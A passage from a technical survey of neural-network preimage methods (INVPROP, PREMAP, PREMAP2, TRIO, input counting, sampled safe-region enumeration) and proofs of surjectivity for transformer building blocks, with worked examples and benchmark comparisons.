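because the added term is zero or negative. The program then replaces y with a linear upper bound, built from the triangle relaxation of each ReLU. The right-hand side becomes a linear function of x, and its minimum over a box is easy to compute. Every choice of γ gives a valid bound, so the program can improve γ by gradient ascent on a graphics processor and doesn't need a linear programming solver.

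The same inequality also works for hidden units. Take the right half of the square, where u lies between −0.5 and 1. The triangle relaxations give y ≤ u/3 + 2/3. With γ = 3,

u ≥ u + 3(0.6 − y) ≥ u + 3(0.6 − u/3 − 2/3) = −0.2

so in this half, every valid input has u of at least −0.2. The smaller range shrinks the triangles, and the upper bound becomes y ≤ 2u/3 + 1/3. A second round with γ = 1.5 gives u ≥ 0.4. Since u is now certainly positive, h1 must be on and h2 off, so y = u and the third round gives u ≥ 0.6. Three rounds have turned a useless bound into the exact edge of the triangle.

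Ordinary verifiers compute the range of each hidden unit from the layers before it. INVPROP also uses the target, which comes after the hidden layers, so a tighter range in any layer can help tighten the ranges in all the others. Repeating the refinement is therefore worthwhile, but it is slow, because the computation needed to refine every layer grows with the square of the network's depth.

On the whole square, u ranges from −1 to 1 and the relaxation gives only y ≤ 1, so INVPROP cannot improve any bound, whatever the value of γ. Even perfect bounds would give only the hexagon. Kotha and colleagues therefore divide C along one of its inputs and enclose the preimage separately in each part, as with the cut at x1 = 0.5.

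Their two-input classifier with a "don't know" output shows the benefit. A single 40-sided enclosure of the inputs assigned to an ordinary class took 3.8 seconds to compute and had 4.39 times the area of the true set. A mixed-integer solver found the best position for each side, which reduced the ratio to 1.47 but took 26 minutes. INVPROP with the input space divided into four quadrants reached a ratio of 1.14 in 12 seconds.

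A user can also get an under-approximation by enclosing the inputs that miss the target, since everything outside that enclosure must hit it. In the running example, the inputs with y of at most 0.6 form a single convex band along the diagonal, so one enclosure without any cuts leaves exactly the two triangles.

### Ten steps back from an obstacle

The main test of INVPROP was backward reachability, which means finding the states from which a system will reach a given region. For safety, the user needs an over-approximation of this set of states, because every state outside the over-approximation is certain to avoid the region.

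Kotha and colleagues used a standard control problem, the double integrator. The state consists of position and velocity, and a small network sets the acceleration. An obstacle covers positions from 4.5 to 5 at velocities between −0.25 and 0.25. One time step of the system can be written as a network with layers of 12, 7 and 2 units, so ten steps form a network of 21 layers. The query is to find the starting states that put the object in the obstacle after ten steps.

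An earlier method, ReBreach-LP, took 43 seconds to produce an enclosure about 4,021 times as large as the preimage. INVPROP took 18 seconds, and its enclosure was 1.46 times as large as the preimage. The claim in the paper's abstract that INVPROP's bounds are over 2,500 times tighter comes from this comparison. The gap is so large partly because ReBreach-LP's bounds get looser with each of the ten steps back. Much of INVPROP's advantage comes from repeated tightening, which reduced the volume of its enclosure by a factor of about 10,000.

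They also tested a drone with a six-dimensional state, looking only one step back and bounding only the three position coordinates with a six-sided box. INVPROP's enclosure was 257 times smaller than the best one from ReBreach-LP, and INVPROP computed it about three times as fast.

The abstract also mentions a model with 167,000 neurons, but used it to test robustness verification rather than to describe a preimage. The model detects objects in images with 8,112 input values, and INVPROP used "the output is wrong" as its output constraint. α,β-CROWN verified 48 of the 116 queries that weren't immediately easy, within five minutes each. Adding INVPROP to the last two hidden layers allowed α,β-CROWN to verify six more.

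### PREMAP: polytopes inside the preimage

PREMAP, developed by Zhang and colleagues from 2023 to 2025, computes both kinds of approximation. To get an under-approximation, it replaces the network with a linear lower bound. If the bound meets the target at some input, the network does too.

In the running example, h1 ≥ α1·u and h2 ≥ −α2·u for any slopes α1 and α2 between 0 and 1, so

y ≥ (α1 − α2)u

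With α1 = 1 and α2 = 0, the bound is y ≥ u. It reaches 0.6 wherever u ≥ 0.6, which covers one whole triangle, or half of the preimage. With equal slopes, the bound is y ≥ 0, which never reaches 0.6, so the polytope is empty. PREMAP therefore chooses the slopes to make the polytope as large as possible.

The method estimates the polytope's size by drawing random points and counting how many fall inside. The count changes in jumps, so gradient ascent can't improve it. Zhang and colleagues replace it with a smooth score that also rises when a point outside the polytope gets closer to the polytope. If a target has several conditions, such as "the score for class 1 is higher than each of the others", each condition gives one inequality, and the polytope consists of the points in the region that satisfy all the inequalities.

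A single polytope can't cover both triangles, so PREMAP splits the region and repeats the process in each part. It always splits the part with the largest estimated gap between the polytope and the preimage. The user can stop at any time and have a valid result, but running it longer makes the result more complete.

Like α,β-CROWN, PREMAP can split on an input or on a ReLU. When it splits on an input, it chooses the input that most improves the approximation. In the running example, splitting on h1 is enough. The part with h1 on gives the first triangle, as before. In the other part, h1 is zero, and setting α2 = 1 gives the bound y ≥ −u, which produces the second triangle.

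Over-approximations use upper bounds in the same way, but here the split alone doesn't give the exact region. With h1 on, y = u + h2. If PREMAP keeps the range of −1 to 1 for the input to h2, the relaxation gives y ≤ 0.5 + 0.5u, which allows every input with u ≥ 0.2. This region and the matching one on the other side have a total area of 0.64, four times the true area. Recomputing the range for u ≥ 0 would show that h2 is off and give the exact triangle.

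The 2025 version attaches a multiplier to each split condition, much as INVPROP does with the output constraint, because recomputing every unit's range with a linear programming solver would take too long. The multipliers made a large difference for some under-approximations. They hardly helped with over-approximations, because the best multipliers were almost always close to zero.

### What PREMAP covered

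The under-approximations show how the difficulty depends on C. Coverage is the estimated share of the preimage that the polytopes contain. PREMAP stopped when coverage reached 90% for the first two rows or 75% for the others, or when it ran out of iterations.

| Network | Inputs that vary | Admissible inputs | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 2 | Whole square | 4 | 94.5% | 1.1 s |
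| Aircraft advice | 3 | Wide range of altitudes, climb rates and times | 15 | 90.8% | 10.8 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | 4 | Range of states | 66 | 75.5% | 31 s |
| Digit classifier | 784 | Every pixel within 0.08 of one image | 290 | 75.1% | 218 s |
| Digit classifier | 784 | Every pixel within 0.09 of one image | 563 | 75.1% | 366 s |
| Digit classifier | 16 | Any 4 × 4 patch in the center of one image | 678 | 42.7% | 514 s |
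| Digit classifier | 56 | Any 8 × 7 patch in a corner of one image | 954 | 21.4% | 677 s |

For the first two networks, PREMAP was hundreds to thousands of times faster than the exact method. The multipliers mattered most for pixel changes of up to 0.09, where coverage without them was only 16.5%.

The last four rows show that the number of inputs alone doesn't determine the difficulty. Letting 784 pixels change slightly was easier than letting 16 pixels in the center take any value. The digit rows used ReLU splits, and large changes in a few important pixels can switch many hidden units on or off.

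Zhang and colleagues also compared PREMAP with an updated version of INVPROP on three controllers. For a simulated lunar lander, both methods found regions inside the preimage that covered about 76% of it, but PREMAP took 8 seconds and INVPROP took 325. For the cart, INVPROP enclosed the preimage more tightly, in a region 1.12 times its volume compared with 1.24 for PREMAP, but took 225 seconds to PREMAP's 6. Zhang and colleagues suggest combining PREMAP's choice of splits with INVPROP's tighter bounds.

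The guarantee applies to each polytope but not to the coverage figure, which is estimated from random points. For one digit image with pixel changes of up to 0.04, α,β-CROWN could not determine whether the label was robust. In 3 seconds, PREMAP produced two polytopes that covered an estimated 100% of the region. This doesn't prove that the label is robust, because even if 10,000 random points all fell inside the polytopes, about 0.03% of the region could still lie outside them and contain an image that the network mislabels.

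Sampling causes a more serious problem when the target is rare. PREMAP measures its progress by the random points that hit the target. If none do, the preimage appears to have no volume, and the program has nothing to guide its search. Ehlers's search for the strongest possible 2 probably has this problem, because random static would almost never reach the required margin. Random points would therefore not guide an under-approximation toward the images that Planet found.

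### PREMAP2: larger images and convolutional networks

Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, made several changes to PREMAP, which together form PREMAP2:

- PREMAP chose the ReLU that divided the random points most evenly. PREMAP2 mainly looks for the unit whose relaxation causes the largest error.
- After a split, PREMAP2 also updates the ranges of earlier layers and of the input. If a unit receives x1 − x2 − 0.1 and must be on, for example, then x1 is at least 0.1 and x2 is at most 0.9.
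- PREMAP drew its random points once, so every split left fewer in each part. PREMAP2 draws more when it needs them. It starts at a point in the region, picks a random direction, jumps to a random place along that line within the region, and repeats.
- PREMAP2 skips the expensive calculation for parts where the random points show nothing to gain, such as parts where no point hits the target.

Choosing better ReLUs to split helped most, followed by skipping calculations. Updating the ranges had only a small effect, because the updates took up much of the time they saved.

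With both programs restricted to ReLU splits, PREMAP2 covered 78% of the cart controller's preimage in 21 seconds, while PREMAP covered 27% in ten minutes. Zhang and colleagues had already reached 75% in about 31 seconds with input splits, which suit problems with few inputs, so most of the gap comes from the type of split.

The results on images are stronger evidence of progress. Björklund and colleagues used 32 × 32 photographs of traffic signs and let a rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels take any colors. Within ten minutes, PREMAP2 covered 90% of the correctly labeled patches in 85% of the tests on a fully connected network, compared with 50% for PREMAP. On a convolutional network, the figures were 70% and 36%. The convolutional network has fewer weights but was harder because its first layer alone has 28,800 ReLUs. As with the digits, patches near the center took longer than those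 near the edge.

PREMAP2 computes both over- and under-approximations, so it can divide the inputs of Kotha and colleagues' "don't know" classifier into three zones. Inputs outside the over-approximation certainly get "don't know", those inside the under-approximation certainly get an ordinary class, and those in between are undecided. PREMAP2 took 6.9 seconds to compute an under-approximation covering 90% of the preimage, and 2.9 seconds to compute an over-approximation 10% larger than the preimage.

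Researchers continue to improve these approximations. *Out of the Shadows* (Koller, Ladner and Althoff, 2026) uses a procedure that *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages* (Hess and Feuerriegel, 2026) calls targeted refinement. Other researchers cover the preimage with statistical guarantees rather than certainty.

### TRIO: a predictor that is easy to invert

Hess and Feuerriegel avoid the approximation problem by training a different kind of predictor, called TRIO:

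F(x) = min over r of [βr + φr(dr(x))]

dr(x) = √((x − cr)ᵀ Ar (x − cr))

Each component r has a center cr and a matrix Ar that defines distance from that center, so the points at a given distance form an ellipse or, in higher dimensions, an ellipsoid. The function φr, which can be a small neural network, is zero at the center and always increases with distance. The component's lowest value is βr, and the predictor outputs the smallest of the components' values.

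Suppose the target is every output of at most g. A minimum is at most g exactly when at least one component is. Since φr always increases, component r is at most g exactly when the distance from its center is at most

Rr = φr⁻¹(g − βr)

The preimage is therefore a union of ellipsoids, one for each component with βr ≤ g. The program has to find only one radius per component, however complicated φr is. The ellipsoids may lie far apart, so the preimage can have several separate parts.

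TRIO can represent the running example almost perfectly. The formula needs a target of the form "at most g", so let the predictor learn 1 − y, with a target of at most 0.4. Two components are enough, centered at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1), with φ(d) = d and β = 0. For the first, use

d(x) = √((x1 − x2 − 1)² + 0.01((x1 − 1)² + x2²))

The second is the same with x1 and x2 swapped. Each ellipse is long, thin and parallel to the diagonal, and the part inside the square is almost exactly one of the triangles.

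The learned preimage almost matches the true one, but the small second term slightly changes the distance. At (0.6, 0), the true value of 1 − y is 0.4, but the predictor gives 0.402, so the learned preimage leaves out a valid input. Hess and Feuerriegel state that "exact" refers to the learned predictor, not to the unknown function it approximates. The ellipsoids describe precisely the inputs for which the predictor meets the target. Whether the real material or power grid also meets the target for those inputs depends on the predictor's accuracy.

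With enough components, TRIO can provably approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired. If its error is at most ε everywhere, every input with F(x) ≤ g − ε is guaranteed to meet the target g under the true function. In the example, a user would ask for slightly less than 0.4 to be safe. But ordinary test data can't establish a bound that holds at every input, so the guarantee is hard to use in practice.

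### How well TRIO worked

The first test used the six-hump camel function, a standard function of two variables with several separate low regions. TRIO produced its ellipses in about 0.01 seconds, and their overlap with the true preimage (the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover) was 0.96. Hess and Feuerriegel also ran PREMAP2 on an ordinary ReLU network with about as many parameters. After 228 seconds, its polytopes had an overlap of 0.80, and doubling the number of splits from 1,024 to 2,048 had hardly changed the result.

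PREMAP2 can analyze a network that is already trained and deployed, whereas TRIO requires training a new predictor. TRIO also handles only a single output with an upper or lower limit, so it doesn't directly cover a classifier that compares ten scores.

In a second set of tests, the true function oscillated more from one test to the next. TRIO's overlap with the true preimage fell from 0.99 to 0.84, even though its description of the learned preimage stayed exact. An ordinary ReLU network's overlap fell further, from 0.98 to 0.68, even when the researchers found that network's preimage by checking a fine grid of points.

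The most practical test was to maximize the power from five renewable generators without overloading a simulated electrical grid. When the objective is linear, as it was here, and C has no other limits, a simple formula gives the best point in each ellipsoid, and the program only has to compare those points. In this test each generator also had a limit, which takes a little more work. TRIO took 7 milliseconds to find settings that averaged 109.5 megawatts, and a full simulation confirmed that all of them were safe.

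A mixed-integer solver applied to an ordinary ReLU network took about 11 seconds and found settings that averaged 113.5 megawatts, but several of them overloaded the simulated grid. As with the porous materials, the solver had found inputs where the surrogate was wrong. A local search on a network with smooth activations took 0.22 seconds and did better than TRIO on power, at 112 megawatts. Its settings were also safe, but it couldn't prove that no better setting existed.

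### Choosing different inputs from the set

A user who wants several different inputs can use an over-approximation to tell when to stop searching. In the running example, the two boxes measure 0.4 on each side and are centered at the solutions (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). The boxes contain every solution, and no point in a box is more than 0.29 from its center. Once the user has found these two solutions, any other solution must lie within 0.29 of one of them.

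An under-approximation supplies the inputs themselves. The user can take a point from each polytope, but some polytopes may be neighbors separated by a split, and points on either side of the split can be nearly identical. The user therefore still needs a diversity measure, but it is easier to apply because the search for a distant point now involves only linear inequalities and no ReLUs. For random draws, the program can pick a polytope with probability proportional to its volume and then pick a random point inside it.

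The description can also be reused when the requirements change. To limit a scarce ingredient, for example, a designer can add one inequality and immediately see which parts of the set remain. With the loop of repeated solver calls, they would have to search the network again. If the description is an under-approximation, any inputs that remain are still valid, but if none remain, there may still be solutions it left out.

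These advantages mostly disappear as the number of inputs grows. Cutting every input range in half once gives 4 boxes for two inputs, 1,024 for ten, and about 10²³⁶ for the 784 pixels of a digit image. Small errors in width also multiply into large errors in volume. An enclosure just 1% too wide in each of 784 directions has about 2,400 times the volume of the set it encloses. Kotha and colleagues expect INVPROP to work best with plain boxes in high dimensions, and to have trouble with shapes such as spheres, whose enclosures need many more sides.

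TRIO has a similar limit. Its proven error bound shrinks in proportion to Q^(−1/d) for Q components and d inputs, provided the true function doesn't change too steeply. Halving the error can therefore take 4 times as many components with two inputs and 32 times as many with five inputs, the most that Hess and Feuerriegel tested. The bound covers the worst case, and a function with a simple structure may need far fewer components.

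PREMAP and PREMAP2 can handle images only because they split on ReLUs instead of cutting the input ranges. But in their image experiments, C was always one given image with small changes or a small patch. A query for any image that a classifier labels a 2 would let all 784 pixels take any value. PREMAP covered less than half of the preimage when just 16 central pixels could take any value. Putting a generator in front of the network would leave fewer inputs to divide but add ReLUs.

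## Counting the inputs and covering them with statistical guarantees, 2019 to 2026

PREMAP proves that every point in its polytopes produces the target, but it only estimates how much of the preimage they cover. Some researchers instead count the admissible inputs that produce the target, without describing them. Others look for regions where, with very high probability, almost every input produces the target.

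The share of inputs that meet a target can distinguish queries that get the same yes-or-no answer. In the running example, the queries y ≥ 0.6 and y ≥ 0.99 both get a "yes" because at least one point in the square meets each target, but 16% of the square meets the first and only 0.01% meets the second. *Counting the Number of Solutions to Constraints* (2020) remarks that a few counterexamples seem acceptable for neural networks, unlike for conventional programs, so it matters how many there are.

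### The counting problem and why it is hard

In *The #DNN-Verification Problem*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) define the count for networks with real-valued inputs as the size of the restricted preimage. If S is the set of unsafe outputs, dividing this size by the size of C gives the violation rate. An engineer can use this rate to choose between two networks that both break a safety rule, or to see whether further training helps. Marzari and colleagues also interpret the rate as the probability of an error, but this is correct only if the inputs in use are spread evenly over C.

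Since a continuous region contains infinitely many points, "size" has to mean either volume or the number of points on a grid. With inputs rounded to two decimals, the unit square has 101 × 101 = 10,201 grid points. Of these, 1,722 (16.9%) give y ≥ 0.6, and a finer grid would come closer to the true 16%.

The problem is #P-complete ("#P" is pronounced "sharp P"). NP problems involve deciding whether a solution exists, where a proposed solution is easy to check, while #P problems involve counting the solutions. The count shows whether any solutions exist, so counting is at least as hard as deciding. It can be much harder. For example, if every clause of a formula has the form "p or q", with no "not", setting all variables to true satisfies it, but counting its solutions is #P-complete.

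The network Lei and colleagues built from a 3SAT problem shows how this difficulty carries over to networks. If every input must lie between −1 and 1, each solution of the 3SAT problem corresponds to exactly one input that produces the target, so counting those inputs also counts the solutions. Marzari and colleagues use a similar one-to-one match in their proof.

### Approximate counts for binarized networks

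Baluta, Shen and colleagues proved in *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And Its Security Applications* (2019) that counting the inputs that satisfy a query is #P-hard for binarized neural networks (BNNs). Their tool, NPAQ, approximates the count. It writes the network and the query as a logical formula and, like UniGen, uses random parity constraints to divide the solutions into cells. It then counts the solutions in one cell and multiplies by the number of cells.

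The helper variables in the formula can distort the count. In one example, the rule "x1 and x3 are both on" has a single solution, but its encoding has two, because one helper variable can take either value. NPAQ therefore counts only distinct settings of the inputs.

The user chooses an error ε and a failure probability δ. If the true count is N, the reported count r satisfies

N/(1 + ε) ≤ r ≤ (1 + ε)N

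with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The default settings are ε = 0.8 and δ = 0.2, so for a true count of 1,000, NPAQ reports a number between 556 and 1,800 at least 80% of the time. Because the error is a factor, the guarantee is just as strong for rare inputs, which random sampling tends to miss.

Baluta and colleagues tested networks with one to three internal blocks, up to 200 units per layer, and 6,280 to 51,410 parameters. The inputs were 10 × 10 digit images or census records with 66 yes-or-no features. NPAQ answered 1,025 of 1,056 queries, each within 24 hours, and 27 of the 31 failures involved the largest type of network.

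Some queries were for the number of images that differ from a given digit in a few pixels and get a different label. For the largest network, an average of 664 of the 5,051 images within two pixels of a digit got a different label. With five changed pixels, NPAQ timed out for 17 of 30 digits. Each digit has about 75 million such images, few enough that a program could have run the network on all of them.

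Counting is more useful when C is too large to test exhaustively. A trojan attack trains a network to give a chosen label to any image that contains a certain small pattern. For one network in these tests, the attack worked on 77.7% of the test images with the pattern, but on only 0.19% of the 2⁹⁶ possible images with it. Almost all of those possible images are noise, so the second figure is a poor measure of the attack's success on real digits.

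### Exact counts with decision diagrams

*BDD4BNN* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) counts inputs exactly by turning a BNN into binary decision diagrams. Each node represents one variable and has two arrows, one for on and one for off. The arrows lead to a final "yes" or "no". Identical parts appear only once, which can make the diagram far smaller than a list of solutions.

Four settings of three pixels satisfy the rule "at least two are on". If the first pixel is on, at least one of the other two must be on, which is true for three of their four settings. If the first pixel is off, both others must be on, which leaves one setting. A program can add up these counts from the bottom of the diagram to the top, visiting each node once.

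A single BNN unit is easy to represent, since the rule "at least k of n" needs only about k(n − k + 1) nodes, but combining units can make the diagram grow exponentially. The team's longer paper, *Precise Quantitative Analysis of Binarized Neural Networks* (2023), describes how their tool limits this growth. It carries C through the network block by block and builds each diagram only for values that can occur there. On two networks with 100 inputs, when C allowed two changed pixels, the tool took a few seconds at most with this method but exceeded eight hours or ran out of memory without it.

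The largest networks had 784 inputs, or four internal blocks with 200 hidden units in total, but for these C contained only images close to a given one. When C contained every possible image, the tool handled a network with 36 inputs, using diagrams with 153 million nodes, but failed on one with 64 inputs and only ten hidden units.

The diagrams answered all 360 robustness queries in a comparison with NPAQ, which answered 294. They were on average 3 to 2,389 times faster, depending on the network, the number of changed pixels and the software used for the diagrams. Checked against the exact counts, NPAQ's error never exceeded 20%, far below the limit it guarantees.

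A decision diagram describes the whole restricted preimage, so it has other uses too. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues used one to find the pixels shared by all images near a certain 8 that a network misread as a 4. A program could also use the diagram to draw exactly uniform samples by choosing each branch in proportion to the number of solutions below it.

### Counting for networks with real-valued inputs

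The exact algorithm by Marzari and colleagues uses a complete solver to check whether any input in a box reaches the target and whether any input misses it. The algorithm excludes the box if no input reaches the target, counts the whole box if no input misses it, and otherwise cuts the box in half and repeats.

Boxes cannot exactly fit the diagonal edges of the triangles in the running example, so the algorithm would keep splitting along these edges until it reached single grid points. On real networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units, it took more than three hours. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

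CountingProVe, their approximate method, finds some violations by random sampling and cuts the box so that about half of them fall on each side. It keeps one side at random and repeats these steps until the exact algorithm can count the violations in the remaining box. Each violation survives s random choices with probability 2⁻ˢ, so multiplying the number of surviving violations by 2ˢ gives the right total on average, even if the cuts split the violations unevenly.

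The method also divides the estimate by 2^β to get a lower bound on the true rate. The result exceeds the true rate with probability at most 2^(−β). Taking the smallest result from t independent runs reduces this maximum probability to 2^(−βt). With β = 0.02 and t = 350, it is 2⁻⁷, or about 0.8%. Counting the inputs that miss the target gives an upper bound in the same way.

For one of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, CountingProVe took four hours to bound the violation rate between 2.35% and 5.22%. Marzari and colleagues convert the lower bound into 23,547 violating points on a grid with three decimal places per input. That count matches a grid over two inputs, but these networks have five, so the grid would contain more than 20 trillion violating points.

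Plain sampling does better at rates like these. For another ACAS Xu network, CountingProVe gave a range from 0.45% to 5.01%, again after about four hours. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023), a million random inputs gave 0.75% in 0.6 seconds, with a margin of error of about 0.02 percentage points at 99% confidence. CountingProVe is worth running only when violations are too rare to turn up in a sample. In that case it has to cut at random, so its lower bound remains valid but may be far too low.

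### Boxes that are probably pure

A violation rate doesn't show where the violations are. The *Enumerating Safe Regions* paper introduces ε-ProVe, which maps the safe and unsafe regions using random samples in place of a solver:

1. It draws n random inputs from a box and runs the network on them.
2. If all of them meet the target, it keeps the box. If none do, it files the box on the other side.
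3. If the results are mixed, it cuts the box in half and tests each part, until the boxes reach a minimum width ε.

Suppose that 1% of a box misses the target. The chance that 300 random samples all avoid this part is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. So if 300 samples all hit the target, the user can say with 95% confidence that at least 99% of the box does. To show that a share of at least R is pure, with a failure probability of δ, the method needs

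n ≥ ln δ / ln R

samples. With R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, that is 1,379. A program that accepts many boxes has more chances to be wrong, so covering 10,000 boxes with the same overall confidence takes about 3,200 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

On a network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to return 335 safe boxes that covered 78.5% of the domain. The exact algorithm took 234 minutes to compute the safe share, which was 79.1%. On a robot navigation network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute to return 545 boxes that covered 64.7% of the domain. The safe share estimated by sampling was 67.6%. In two other tests, ε-ProVe accepted the entire domain as safe, and a complete solver confirmed that there were no violations.

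There is also a coverage guarantee. If the preimage consists of boxes at least k times as wide as ε, the method finds at least

((k − 2)/k)^d

of its volume, where d is the number of inputs. For k = 10, this is 64% with two inputs and 33% with five. The guarantee doesn't apply to the running example, because no finite set of boxes makes up a triangle. Boxes can still approximate one. A staircase of nine boxes covers 90% of each triangle, where PREMAP needs a single polytope.

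### RF-ProVe: letting a forest propose the boxes

Cutting boxes in half can produce thousands of fragments. Marzari, Bicego and colleagues (2026), in *On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds*, aim for fewer, larger boxes with a method called RF-ProVe, first released in November 2025. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network on them, then trains a random forest to predict the labels. Each tree divides the inputs into boxes with tests such as "x1 > 0.7". Boxes containing only hits become candidates.

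A box with few training points may look pure by chance. RF-ProVe therefore uses active resampling, which draws fresh samples inside the box, using the formula above with R = 99.5% and δ = 0.1%, and discards the box if any sample misses the target. For a simulated lunar lander, this reduced the share of the returned volume outside the preimage from 3.5% to 0.3%, and the number of boxes from 190 to 42.

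The comparison included the exact method of Matoba and Fleuret. Each cell gives the number of regions and the time:

| Network | Exact | PREMAP | ε-ProVe | RF-ProVe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft advice | 131 in 6,352 s | 15 in 12.8 s | 122 in 0.65 s | 15 in 0.3 s |
| Balancing a pole on a cart | – | 66 in 32 s | 72 in 2 s | 22 in 4.5 s |
| Lunar lander | – | 97 in 85 s | 440 in 12 s | 42 in 59 s |
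| Formation flight | – | 1,002 in 656 s | 4,929 in 260 s | 136 in 66 s |

All the approximate methods reached the required coverage of 75% or 90% on the first three tasks. On formation flight, where the requirement was 90%, RF-ProVe reached 90.1%, ε-ProVe 85.0% and PREMAP 78.7%. PREMAP's polytopes contain no wrong inputs, whereas up to 0.5% of the volume from the two sampling methods was wrong. The table leaves out PREMAP2, which is faster than PREMAP.

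These measured results are more convincing than the formal guarantees behind them. The 99.9% confidence applies to each box separately, so the chance that at least one of 136 boxes falls short can be much higher than 0.1%. RF-ProVe also skips the fresh samples if a box already contains enough training points. Those points aren't a fair test, because RF-ProVe used them to set the sides of the box.

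The coverage theorem requires a great many training points. For the four-input cart, the published settings would require more than 1.4 billion, but Marzari and colleagues used 20,000. The experiments' coverage figures therefore come from 10,000 random test points, much as PREMAP's do.

### Training safety certificates with enumerated violations

In October 2026, Clement and colleagues used this kind of enumeration to improve the networks that certify which states of a robot are safe. The earlier training procedure looked for violations with a gradient attack, which searches only near its current point. If the attack found none, a mixed-integer solver checked the whole state space. Often the attack had missed a violation elsewhere, and the solver took a long time to find it before training resumed with one more example.

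Their version trains a random forest to locate regions of violations, samples many states from them, and retrains the certificate on the sampled states that do violate it. The solver still makes the final check. In the results below, "certified" is the share of truly safe states that the finished certificate marks as safe.

| System | State variables | Gradient attack | Enumeration |
|---|---|---|---|
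| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% certified in 219 s | 97.4% in 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% in 5,793 s | 94.6% in 1,287 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% in 8,326 s | 45.0% in 1,970 s |
| Small racing car | 4 | Not finished after 150 min | 61.6% in 1,729 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% in 7,955 s | 69.9% in 1,732 s |

The size of the speedup is uncertain because each figure is an average over three random starts and the gradient attack's times varied widely. For the robot arm, the standard deviation of those times was larger than the mean. Enumeration certified slightly less for the cart, where the violations have curved boundaries that boxes fit poorly.

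For the robot arm, sampling states at random from the whole domain did not produce a verified certificate within 5,000 training steps, while enumeration produced one in about 2,100. The forest evidently helps by directing the samples to regions where violations are common.

Clement and colleagues also used the racing car's certificate to override unsafe steering commands. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the car crashed every time with the ordinary controller and never with the override. However, the solver's proof applies only to a surrogate network that approximates the car's motion.

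### What 95% coverage can miss

If a method guarantees 95% coverage with 99% confidence, its regions will contain at least 95% of the preimage's volume in at least 99% of runs. The uncovered part may differ from the rest. Boxes tend to leave out sharp corners, and samples tend to miss small separate parts.

In the running example with y ≥ 0.6, again under the constraint x2 ≤ 0.604, one triangle keeps its full area of 0.08, while the other shrinks to 0.000008, or 0.01% of the preimage. A method can miss the small triangle entirely and still correctly report 99.9% coverage. But the small triangle is the only part of the preimage where x2 > x1. A designer who needs such an input would wrongly conclude that none exists, although a complete solver would find one at once.

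Purity has the same limitation. If 0.01% of a domain is unsafe, 3,500 random samples will all be safe about 70% of the time, in which case ε-ProVe will accept the whole domain as one safe box. About three million safe samples are enough to show, with 95% confidence, that the unsafe share is below one in a million, but no number of samples can show that it is zero.

Marzari and colleagues answer that exact enumeration is #P-hard and that provable methods already struggle with networks of this size. They recommend RF-ProVe for applications where "soundness can be slightly relaxed" in exchange for a compact map of most of the preimage. That trade is reasonable for a designer who wants a range of options, because running the network on the chosen input exposes any mistake. The map isn't enough for someone who needs to know that no unsafe input exists.

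Clement and colleagues deal with this by using the enumeration only during training. They test every sampled state before training on it, so an impure region only wastes samples. A missed region is more serious because it "would leave violations unaddressed", but the solver checks the entire state space and won't certify the network while any violations remain. This requires a network small enough for a complete solver. Their main experiments used certificates with two hidden layers of 32 units each.

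## Whether generative models can produce every output: results of 2025 and 2026

A complete solver can check a safety certificate with 64 hidden units, but a language model with billions of weights is far too large for it. For such models, some researchers have tried to prove surjectivity instead. A function is surjective if every output is produced by at least one input. A proof of surjectivity therefore shows, without a search, that the answer to the invertibility query is "yes" for every target.

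The running example isn't surjective onto the real numbers. Even if x1 and x2 can take any value, |x1 − x2| is never negative, so no input gives y = −1. *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) examines which building blocks of modern networks also have outputs that no input can produce.

### What "almost always surjective" means

Any design has some weights for which it cannot produce every output. If all the weights are zero, for instance, the output never changes. Jiang and Haghtalab therefore call a design almost always surjective if the weight settings that fail have zero volume among all possible settings, as a line has zero area in a square. The definition also allows a network to miss a set of outputs with zero volume.

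| Building block | Almost always surjective? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Any continuous layer with pre-layer normalization | Yes | The output is the input plus a bounded term |
| Retention, a type of linear attention | Yes | The output grows with the cube of the input |
| Standard attention on its own | No | Averaging can keep some outputs small |
| Two-layer ReLU or GELU network on its own | No | With positive output weights, the output has a lowest possible value |

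The running example belongs in the last row because both of its hidden units have an output weight of +1. A "no" in the table means only that the failing weight settings have nonzero volume. For example, changing the output weight of h2 to −1 gives y = h1 − h2 = x1 − x2, which reaches every real number.

In a language model, attention combines information from different positions in a text. Each position's output is a weighted average over that position and the earlier ones. For some parameter settings, as the second position's input grows, its share in its own average shrinks so quickly that its output stays bounded. With these settings, no input produces both a small first output and a very large second one.

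Retention adds the same kind of terms without averaging them. If each input is a single number a, the first output is ca³ for some constant c, so setting a to the cube root of b/c produces any target b. Later outputs have the form ma + na³, which also takes every value when n is nonzero. The proof for vectors is harder but uses a similar idea.

### Why adding the input back makes every output reachable

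Pre-layer normalization turns a layer f into

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

Layer normalization (LN) subtracts the average of x's entries, divides by their spread, and applies a fixed scale and shift. LN(x) stays within a fixed distance of zero however large x is, so the term f(LN(x)) on its own cannot produce any output longer than some maximum M.

Adding x to the bounded term removes the limit on the output. Suppose x is a single number, the bounded term always lies between −1 and 1, and the target is 5. At x = 4 the output is at most 5, and at x = 6 it is at least 5. Since the output changes continuously, it must equal 5 for some x from 4 to 6.

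For vectors, Jiang and Haghtalab rewrite g(x) = y as

x = y − f(LN(x))

The right-hand side has norm at most ‖y‖ + M, so it maps the closed ball of that radius into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous function that does this has at least one fixed point. The two sides are equal at a fixed point, so that point is an input that produces y.

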